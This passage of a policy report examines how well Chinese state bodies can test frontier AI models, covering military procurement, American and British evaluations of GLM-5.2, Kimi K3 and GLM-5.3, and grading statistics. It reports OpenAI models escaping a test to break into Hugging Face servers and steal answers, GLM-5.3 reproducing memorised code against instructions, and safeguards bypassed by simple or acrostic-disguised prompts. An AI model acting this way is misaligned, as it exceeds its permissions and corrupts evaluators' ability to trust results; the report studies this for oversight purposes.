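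The twelve-to-one ratio may reflect DeepSeek's fame and availability more than a judgement on quality. DeepSeek had become famous in January 2025, its models were free to download, and purchasing officers rarely have to defend choosing a famous product. A tender also records what the buyer wanted before the supplier delivered anything. Only the acceptance tests, which the military seldom publishes, would show whether the buyer measured the model's performance at all.

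Military users may not choose the strongest versions either. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the main hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command had adopted a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters to suggest treatments to doctors. DeepSeek made its model of that size by training one of Meta's Llama models on the output of its much larger R1. Even thorough tests of the smaller model would not have shown the hospital how capable a model DeepSeek could build.

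Military researchers compare models, but not always convincingly. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted an early Llama model into a military question-answering system called ChatBIT. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT did better than some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. Readers therefore cannot tell which tasks the models attempted or how hard the researchers tried to get the best performance from the other models. One paper is weak evidence about the whole academy, whose better work may well be secret.

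The National University of Defense Technology has a stronger technical record. It built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 until 2016, so it has people who know how to run very large computing jobs. They could presumably host a big open-weight model and run long tests on it. It is unknown whether they do this to compare the leading Chinese firms' models.

### Fitness for a task and the limits of a model

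A military tester and a frontier tester can run the same model on the same task and want opposite things from it. The military tester wants to know whether a tool will work every time. The frontier tester wants to know whether the model can do the task at all. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

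1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

while the chance that every attempt succeeds is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, the first is about 99.9% and the second about 0.1%. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts at the simulated network attack was important news for a capability evaluation, because it showed that the model could do the whole thing. An officer who was buying a tool for that job would have rejected it.

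Military buyers also have requirements unrelated to a model's ability. A model may have to run without an internet connection, on Chinese chips, inside a vehicle or a command post. It should fail predictably when an enemy feeds it false data. CSET's Sam Bresnick read 59 Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts for a 2024 study and found that many of the experts doubted whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for military use. An older, smaller model that behaves consistently may be the right choice for a buyer with those doubts.

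Chen's April article gives an idea of the tasks that interest Beijing. It refers to the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran for combining intelligence, supporting decisions, recognising targets, combat operations and influencing opinion. The PLA would have good reason to test models on such tasks, and a large enough set of tests could partly rank them. If every supplier's model attempted the same 500 intelligence problems, one that was far ahead of the rest would probably stand out. But a buyer who only needs a good enough tool has no reason to make the problems harder once several models pass, and without harder problems the tests can't measure how far ahead the best model is.

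### The military's technology scouts

The PLA also has local teams assigned to monitor commercial technology, called National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Rapid Response Groups. The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, oversees them through its Science and Technology Commission. Asia Society says that the teams date from 2018, connect commercial breakthroughs to military users, and are visibly active in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen.

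Open records suggest that the local teams have kept working through the recent purges in the PLA, even though Liu Guozhi, who led the commission from 2016 to 2021, disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of academicians in March 2026.

Asia Society concludes that the technology scouting teams give the PLA a direct way to track frontier AI and pass assessments upwards. The teams' existence and general purpose are documented. It is reasonable to infer that they follow frontier language models in particular, since technology scouts would be unlikely to ignore such a widely discussed technology. The contents of their assessments are unknown.

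The three cities are not obvious places to look for advanced AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou; Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance in Beijing; and MiniMax in Shanghai. There may be teams in the companies' home cities too, and scouts can travel. But the known locations fit a broader search for useful hardware, drones and electronics at least as well as they fit close monitoring of a few AI laboratories.

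Scouting and measuring also require different skills. A scout visits a company, watches a demonstration, talks to engineers and asks whether the product could help a military unit. Visits can reveal things that no benchmark does, such as a sudden change in what a firm's researchers are working on, but they can also mislead, because the company chooses the demonstration. If an officer reports that a firm has "made a breakthrough", headquarters has a good reason to order a test, but it still needs someone to run it.

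### Hidden capacity or little capacity?

The MSS could be doing a good deal of testing in secret, since nobody would expect it to publish the results. The United States is also moving towards secret tests of AI models' hacking ability, and Asia Society expects the National Security Agency, America's signals-intelligence service, to insist on a major role in them. An MSS programme would be even easier to hide, because it could test open-weight Chinese models offline.

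The work doesn't require a large institution either. Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. According to Martin, two of its operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A well-funded intelligence service can presumably do at least as well.

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, goes further and says that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". If that is right, the security services may be able to borrow the firms' engineers. But an engineer's assessment of their own employer's model is not independent, even when the security services request it.

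The case for limited testing capacity rests on the public traces that such programmes usually leave. A serious programme has to recruit evaluation engineers, buy computing power and develop methods, and some of this tends to show up in job advertisements, papers and tenders. Ordinary military use of DeepSeek left such traces within months. The reported traces are much more about using models than measuring their limits.

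Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models and propose a permanent centre to do it, according to a summary of their paper in AI Safety in China. They work outside the security system and would probably not know about a secret programme, so their view is better evidence about the civilian government's capacity than about the MSS's.

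A lack of public traces is much weaker evidence against a small programme than against a large one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a programme exists, and a thorough search of hiring, papers and purchasing then finds nothing. If the programme would be a team of ten inside CNITSEC, with perhaps a 20% chance of leaving a public trace, the probability that it exists falls only to about 44%. If it would be a large institute with broad expertise and an 80% chance of leaving a trace, the probability falls to about 17%. The 50%, 20% and 80% figures are only illustrative.

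The MSS can probably test how well Chinese open-weight models hack, and has probably tried, because it regards AI hacking as a serious danger, has the right experts and can get the models for free. A broad secret programme that ranks the leading firms on research and general ability is much less likely, although outsiders cannot rule it out.

Even sound results from secret tests might not reach the officials who regulate AI companies. A finding based on unpublished flaws in other people's software would reveal that the MSS knows about them, so the ministry would have a strong reason to share only the conclusion, and only with a few people. The CAC or MIIT might then hear that a model was dangerous without seeing the evidence, and could not check whether the testers had measured the danger well.

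## Who noticed recent Chinese advances first?

Outsiders can't see secret tests, but they can see how officials behaved when a Chinese firm suddenly moved ahead. This happened with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and three times in the summer of 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Each time, the developer knew first and chose when to tell everyone else. American government testers measured all four models soon after release. There is no public account of a Chinese state body measuring any of them before the developer announced it.

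### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025. A week later, investors cut the market value of the American chipmaker Nvidia by almost $600 billion in one day, because R1 seemed to show that a Chinese firm could come close to the best American models with far fewer chips.

On the day of the release, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang had invited experts and business people to comment on the government's draft annual work report. The state news agency Xinhua named Liang among the speakers. This suggests that central officials already knew the firm was important. Yet *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by the success of the country's developers.

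Both accounts can be true. Officials must have chosen Liang before 20 January, so they were not reacting to the excitement over R1. But an official who only read the news could have put him on the list. DeepSeek had set off a price war among Chinese AI firms in May 2024, and on 26 December it had published the weights of V3, the model from which it developed R1. The prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy publicly praised V3 the same day.

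The invitation is therefore good evidence that someone in central government thought highly of the company, but weak evidence that anyone had tested its models. CAICT's Fangsheng benchmark had been running for about a year by then. Its results may have helped Liang get invited, but no public account links them to the invitation.

Singer and Sheehan infer Chinese leaders' surprise at R1 mainly from what happened next. Leaders invited AI entrepreneurs to high-level party meetings, encouraged local governments to use AI in critical infrastructure, and promised new laws and policies. Before R1, policy had rested on the belief that China needed to catch up. The abrupt change is consistent with leaders having just learned something, but they may have learned it from foreign headlines and share prices. They could also have known DeepSeek well without expecting R1 to be so good.

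The leadership seems to have made the opposite mistake a few years earlier, when it overestimated Chinese AI. Singer and Sheehan write that between 2020 and 2022 many in the party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, and had perhaps overtaken it. Chinese firms did dominate the world market for facial recognition. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became clear that China was behind in the technology that now mattered most. Regular measurement of general-purpose models might have prevented the later underestimate. It would have helped less with the earlier overestimate, because officials were watching a different kind of AI.

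Some officials acted to protect DeepSeek. The technology news site The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the provincial government was screening potential investors. Officials could have taken both steps without knowing how DeepSeek's R1 model performed in tests.

The American government measured R1 much sooner but made little use of the results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested R1 within a week of its release. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI did not publish an evaluation of DeepSeek's models until the end of September, when it found them behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Someone judging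 only by publications would have wrongly concluded that the American government took eight months to examine R1, and could easily make the same mistake about Beijing.

### GLM-5.2

Private companies published the first outside results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. By 25 June, two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found that it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai might have trained the model illicitly on the output of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

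CAISI finished its own assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The full report by CAISI includes these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
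|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

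The first two columns compare two Chinese rivals, which scored almost the same except on hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench, but each score there has a margin of error of about five points. Any Chinese official could conclude from this table that Z.ai had not gained a clear lead over DeepSeek in general ability.

The private firms and CAISI seem to disagree about how close GLM-5.2 was to the American models, probably because they tested different skills. Finding a flaw is usually easier than turning it into a working attack. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, Z.ai later reported 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack, CAISI scored them at 21.4% and 38.1%. A government relying on the quickest results available in June would have thought the gap had closed.

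### What a lag of a few months means

CAISI usually summarises such results in two ways, as points on its ability scale and as months behind the American frontier. On the scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves half of a set of equally hard tasks has odds of 1. A model 100 points stronger has odds of 10^0.25, or about 1.78, so it would solve about 64% of the tasks (1.78/2.78), and a model 200 points stronger would solve about 76%.

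The same lead looks smaller on very hard tasks. If the weaker model solves 10% of them, a model 100 points stronger would solve about 16%.

A Chinese model's lag in months is how much earlier the best American models reached the same level, so it depends on how fast the American models were improving. If a Chinese model is 200 points behind and the best American models gain 400 points a year, the lag is six months. If they gain 800 points a year, the lag is three months, even though the gap in ability is the same. A shrinking lag can therefore mean that the best American models are improving faster.

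UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. American models improved very quickly over the same period, so the gap in ability may have narrowed less than the gap in months.

The British test design was simple enough for another state to copy. The testers gave each model 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. A technically minded beginner could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest normally need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels, but on longer simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.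 UK AISI treats the result on simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

CAISI's estimates also depend on which abilities it measures. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier in overall ability. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, V4-Pro was five months behind. Both results can be right, since a model may be better at some things than others, but it would be a mistake to plot them on one graph and treat the difference as progress.

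### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the joint British and American assessment placed its hacking ability above GLM-5.2's but well below that of the strongest American models.

UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two American models had completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders and noisy attacks carried no penalty, so even completing the whole attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

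GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, so a different set-up can evidently change a score by a few points. The eight-point gap between the two Chinese models was a modest lead at most.

In *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, Uren (2026) interprets the joint assessment as placing Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier. That is a fair reading of the chart, but the estimate is based on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to test the model more fully once it had the weights.

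There is no public record of what Chinese officials knew about Kimi K3 before 16 July. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes Xi Jinping's speech at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, in which he promised a new international organisation for AI cooperation and called for AI systems to stay under human control. The timing is weak evidence of a link between the speech and the model, because leaders' speeches take weeks to prepare and the conference had a fixed date. Moonshot, which had a stand at the conference, may have chosen that week for the release because of it.

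No one visibly stopped the release of Kimi K3, and Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. By then the commerce ministry had begun talking with several AI firms about limiting foreign access. Officials may have judged Kimi K3 safe to release, or they may not have examined it.

### What the American and British testers can and cannot do

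These two institutes offer the best available evidence of what a government tester can achieve. To test Chinese models, they mostly needed skill and computing power. Running the tests can be cheap. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The main expense is the staff who build the network, run the model properly and work out why an attempt failed.

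Measuring the distance to the frontier also requires access to the strongest closed models, for which the institutes rely on agreements with American companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the American institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models before release later that year. UK AISI has also tested GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For the comparison with GLM-5.2, CAISI used American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have done.

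A Chinese institute could run all of that comparison's tests on the Chinese models. It would have to test the American models through their public services, with the safeguards on, and might therefore underestimate how far ahead those models were. This problem would not affect a comparison between Moonshot and Z.ai.

The American arrangements are voluntary, including the pre-release testing scheme in the executive order of June 2026. Chatham House pointed out in July that the new approval windows also open too late for some dangers. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the test answers. This happened before government testers would have been due to see the models.

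CAISI also has little power of its own. NIST can issue testing standards but cannot make them binding. Just Security describes CAISI as underfunded even for its present duties and estimates that a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year. Either government could easily afford that, so if China has no similar institute, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

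Publications are a poor guide to what these bodies know. Just Security objects that UK AISI's published work covered only American systems until 2026. Yet the institute has now disclosed that it tested leading open-weight models internally for much of 2025, which outsiders could not have learned from its website at the time.

### GLM-5.3 and the delay

On 14 August 2026, less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced a successor that was much better at hacking. The company said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

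*GLM-5.3*, the description Z.ai published with the weights, says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. The improvement itself can't have been much of a surprise, because Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. The company seems to have misjudged the speed. If so, a ministry that had asked Z.ai in June for an honest forecast would have been given one that was too low.

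The company reported that ExploitBench scores rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. If these were success rates on equally hard tasks, the odds of success would have risen by a factor of 3.7, or roughly 230 points on a scale like CAISI's. This conversion is only approximate because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress.

GLM-5.3's size would not have revealed its jump in capability, because Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. At about 753 billion parameters, the model is also far below the size limit in China's later draft export rules.

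Of the four cases, this one also came closest to a capability lead over other Chinese firms, though only in one field. In Z.ai's table, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, more than 20 points below GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was barely ahead at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.3% for DeepSeek's newest model. On a general test of work in a computer terminal, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2% and Kimi K3 88.3%. An official who looked only at general benchmarks would have seen several firms level.

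Even the lead in building attacks is hard to measure from the company's figures. On another test, ExploitGym, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Kimi K3 completed 36. Z.ai did not use clock time but adjusted the hours for each model's usual speed, which it took as 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. If that means each model could write as much as it normally would in the time allowed, GLM-5.3 had about 828,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 had 288,000, ignoring the time spent running tools. Kimi K3 would have had a comparable allowance only in the six-hour version, where it completed 70 tasks. The lead would then shrink to 105 to 70.

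*GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, interprets the same footnote differently. It takes the adjustment to mean that the models had equal token allowances, in which case the larger lead stands. The wording allows either interpretation, but the first seems to fit better. Once it had the weights, a state tester could have settled the matter by running both models.

### Was the state involved in the delay?

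Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026): Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak. The list does not include CAICT, CNITSEC or any ministry.

Some of the testers have links to the state. The two universities are public, and the state-owned telecoms group China Mobile has controlled Venustech since 2024. Tsinghua is also a member of CnAISDA. But Z.ai, which was founded by Tsinghua researchers, chose these partners itself, so their tests were hardly an independent check by the government. Employees of a state-owned firm might pass on what they saw, though nothing public suggests anyone asked them to.

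The partners' work did give the state useful information by another route. Their tests found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, and Z.ai reported them to China's two national vulnerability databases, one run by CNCERT and the other by CNITSEC, the state-security evaluation centre. Staff there could see evidence of the model's ability from outside a benchmark, including flaws that people had missed for years.

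The number of flaws found would be difficult to turn into a measurement of capability because it depends on how many programs the testers searched, how much computing power they used and how much human experts helped. Axios also credits the finds to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so older versions may have contributed. If another firm reported 500 flaws, its model might be weaker, or the firm might have spent a fifth as much on the search.

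Nothing that Z.ai or Reuters published indicates that officials asked for the delay. The company described the decision as its own. According to noze, it released the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline, but this does little to settle the question because an official review could also have finished early. A Chinese firm that had received a quiet request from a ministry might well prefer to announce a voluntary safety measure, and the commerce ministry's talks with AI firms that summer gave officials an opportunity to make such a request.

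The quality of the safeguards is slightly better evidence. Researchers at Anthropic reported in late September that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful protection against misuse. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricted access, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Still, if a state body examined the model during the delay, it either failed to notice these weaknesses or accepted them.

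Z.ai gave itself a small regulatory role in the licence for GLM-5.3. A company with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a security review before it can offer the model as a hosted service. Z.ai carries out the review and decides what it covers.

### What outsiders found once they had the weights

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 23 days after the weights came out. It called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's tests suggested a similar gap. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, whose first version Anthropic had announced in April.

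Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, published its results at the end of October. It tested the official weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

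Irregular also found a problem that could mislead any state tester. It hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that in about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model used the original code, which it remembered from training. Comparing a program with a remembered copy is much easier than spotting a flaw in unfamiliar code. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the model's weights. A tester who counted only correct answers would overestimate the model's skill at finding new flaws.

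Japan's AI Safety Institute also evaluated GLM-5.3 and reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's own claim that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on such tests.

In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 announced that Tulongfeng, its closed system for finding software flaws, had matched Mythos. Baptista and Chen noted in August that nobody had independently verified this. Z.ai's announcement about GLM-5.3 was no better supported on the day it appeared, but by November two governments and two companies had tested the model themselves. They could do so because Z.ai had published its weights for anyone to download.

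Chinese state bodies could have done the same from 25 August, and perhaps 11 days earlier if one of Z.ai's partners had given them access. No outside tester, in China or abroad, could tell from the weights how long Z.ai had been using the model before announcing it.

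## How far do state testers depend on the firms' own results and models?

State testers can run a model when its weights are published, but they may still depend on AI companies for the model that grades the answers, the software that runs the test or the only available safety results. The Chinese state-backed testers that publish their methods mostly measure performance themselves rather than copy the firms' scores. Their greater weakness is that they try each task only a few times, so they can miss abilities that a developer has already seen.

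### What the firms publish

Chinese firms publish very few safety results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that matched a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those models had the result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

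An official relying only on public documents would therefore not have known how 95% of these models performed in safety tests. The article points out that the firms may have tested many of them privately. The CAC also receives the self-assessments that firms file for registration. The count seems to give minor variants the same weight as flagship models, so the share without public safety results may be smaller among the strongest models.

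According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Officials thus expect developers to report dangerous abilities, but have no routine test that would show whether a developer had failed to do so.

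Capability scores are much easier to find, because good ones attract customers. But the firm chooses the tests and the settings, as Z.ai did for its hacking results. CAISI needed its own private programming test to show that GLM-5.2 was weaker than Z.ai's description implied.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory also prefers its own measurements. Liu and colleagues took the general-ability scores in the July 2025 edition of their risk report from OpenCompass, the laboratory's public testing platform, and ran further tests where results were missing. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, even a researcher at a Chinese developer mentions judging new models through Western evaluators such as Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis. Chinese officials can read the same evaluators' results, but they would then depend on foreigners instead of Chinese firms.

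### Whose models and tools the testers use

The Shanghai laboratory and Beijing's city-level safety institute, Beijing-AISI, describe their methods in enough detail to show what they borrow. These are the main tools that Tong and colleagues in Beijing and Liu and colleagues in Shanghai name:

| Tool | Use | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Main judge model in Beijing-AISI's ForesightSafety Bench | OpenAI |
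| CAI | Agent framework for the Shanghai hacking tests of 2026 | Alias Robotics, a Spanish company |
| Burp Suite | Web-security tool that the agents operate in those tests | PortSwigger, a British company |
| Inspect | Software for the Shanghai agent tasks of 2025 | UK AISI |
| OpenCompass | Software for the other Shanghai tests of general ability in 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory |

None of these tools comes from a Chinese company whose models the two bodies tested, so Alibaba and Moonshot had no obvious way to influence the results through them. The hacking tests don't need a judge model, because the agent has to retrieve a hidden string of text and a computer can check whether the string is correct.

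Beijing-AISI relies more heavily on a single company. Its benchmark has funding from two departments of the Beijing city government, but the institute used an American model, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, for much of the grading. That version was also one of the 22 models it tested. The institute chose GPT-4o because earlier research had found that its safety judgments agreed closely with those of human experts.

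That was a reasonable choice. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large* (2026) compared many judges and found GPT-4o the best overall. The best judges reached an F1 score of about 96%, a measure that combines the share of bad answers a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The study also found that models which refuse to handle harmful material are poor judges of it, because they may decline to grade the answer.

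Using GPT-4o as the judge has practical drawbacks for a state tester, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI does not officially offer its service in mainland China. The tester would have to send every question and answer to OpenAI, so it could not use GPT-4o to grade secret material such as unpublished software flaws. Once OpenAI withdraws a version, nobody can exactly repeat the grading done with it.

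A Chinese open-weight judge would avoid these problems. The same study found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on one powerful chip, agreed well with human judges on basic tasks. But Alibaba would then have made both the judge and some of the models being tested.

The test questions can create a similar dependence. Researchers at Beijing-AISI wrote some questions themselves, had unnamed "high-performance models" produce more from them, and screened the results by hand. If one of those models was also tested, it may have had an advantage on questions written in its own style.

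### How a judge model distorts a score

A judge model from the tested firm may favour that firm's answers. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and two colleagues reported that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise their own writing and tended to rate it above text that human readers considered equally good. The judge and the tested model may also lack the same knowledge. If Alibaba's training data left out a certain chemical hazard, an Alibaba chatbot might recommend a dangerous mixture and an Alibaba judge might pass the answer.

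A judge that is weaker than the tested model has a different problem, since it can't reliably tell whether a difficult answer is right. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, *r* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The reported score is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose a judge marks a share *r* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong answers as correct. If *r* and *f* are the same for two models, the reported gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (*r* − *f*). With *r* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.25, a model that gets 80% of the answers right scores 65% and one that gets 50% right scores 50%, so a 30-point lead is reported as 15 points.

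A weak judge is most likely to misunderstand the strongest model's answers. If the judge accepted only 60% of that model's correct answers, the model's score would fall to 53% and its lead would almost disappear. A government looking for a capability lead should worry more about this error than about favouritism, because the error makes the leading firm look ordinary.

Beijing-AISI mainly used GPT-4o to decide whether an answer broke a safety rule. GPT-4o was about 15 months old when the study came out, and some of the tested models were much stronger, but a weaker model can usually recognise an insult or instructions for fraud.

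Small grading errors still matter when the scores are close. In Beijing-AISI's tests for fields such as finance and health care, the published percentages imply 30 questions in each of eight fields, or 240 per model. When the testers did not try to trick the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max broke the rules in 0.42% of its answers and Moonshot's Kimi K2 in 0.83%. Those rates amount to one answer and two answers, so a single wrong grade could create or remove the difference.

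Automated judges perform worse when a request is disguised. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven automated judges on answers from four Chinese models. Most of the researchers work for the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK or an affiliate, and one is at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They disguised 538 risky questions in Chinese in 21 ways to produce another 8,877. The models gave unsafe answers to between 1% and 3% of the plain questions and between 12% and 30% of the disguised ones.

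None of the seven judges was best at both catching unsafe answers and avoiding false alarms. All of them caught fewer unsafe answers when the questions involved acrostics, which hide a message in, for example, the first character of each line. A tester who relied on one judge might report that a model had resisted the acrostics when the judge had missed its unsafe answers.

### Why a few attempts can miss an ability

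Even a perfect judge can only grade what the model does during the test. If a model completes a difficult attack in 2% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten attempts (1 − 0.98^10) and about 98% in 200. A tester who stops at ten will probably conclude that the model can't do it, while a developer who makes 200 attempts will almost certainly know that it can. An attacker can also keep trying and may need only one success.

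A short run of failures proves very little. If a model fails all of five attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 45%, because a model with that rate would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). After 200 failures in a row, the limit falls to about 1.5%.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues allowed only five attempts at each hacking task and stopped each attempt after 80 steps on the simplest tasks and 150 on the others. A model that needed 200 steps to get into a network would therefore have failed however often it tried. In 2025, the laboratory gave models one attempt at each coding problem and a limit of 75 messages on the agent tasks.

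A real model's attempts are not fully independent of one another. If the model lacks a necessary piece of knowledge, it may fail 200 times in the same way. The developer still has an advantage, because its engineers can read the failed attempts, improve the tools and train the model further.

Tests of safeguards also involve too little effort. Tong and colleagues tried to get past each model's refusals with five prompts from a public collection. Developers can train their models to resist well-known prompts, so a model that resists all five may still fail against a new prompt.

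### Computing power and staff

More attempts take more computing power, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and that American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive to produce enough chips domestically.

According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), several people said that American restrictions leave Chinese developers with fewer resources for testing. People in the Chinese industry have an interest in saying this, because they want the restrictions lifted. But the claim is plausible, because a company short of chips will probably put serving its paying customers before testing.

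Chinese-made chips help less with testing than with training. Huawei links thousands of its weaker chips into very large clusters, which Graylin and colleagues consider a workable way to train models but much less effective at lowering the cost of running them. Testing consists largely of running finished models, often many times.

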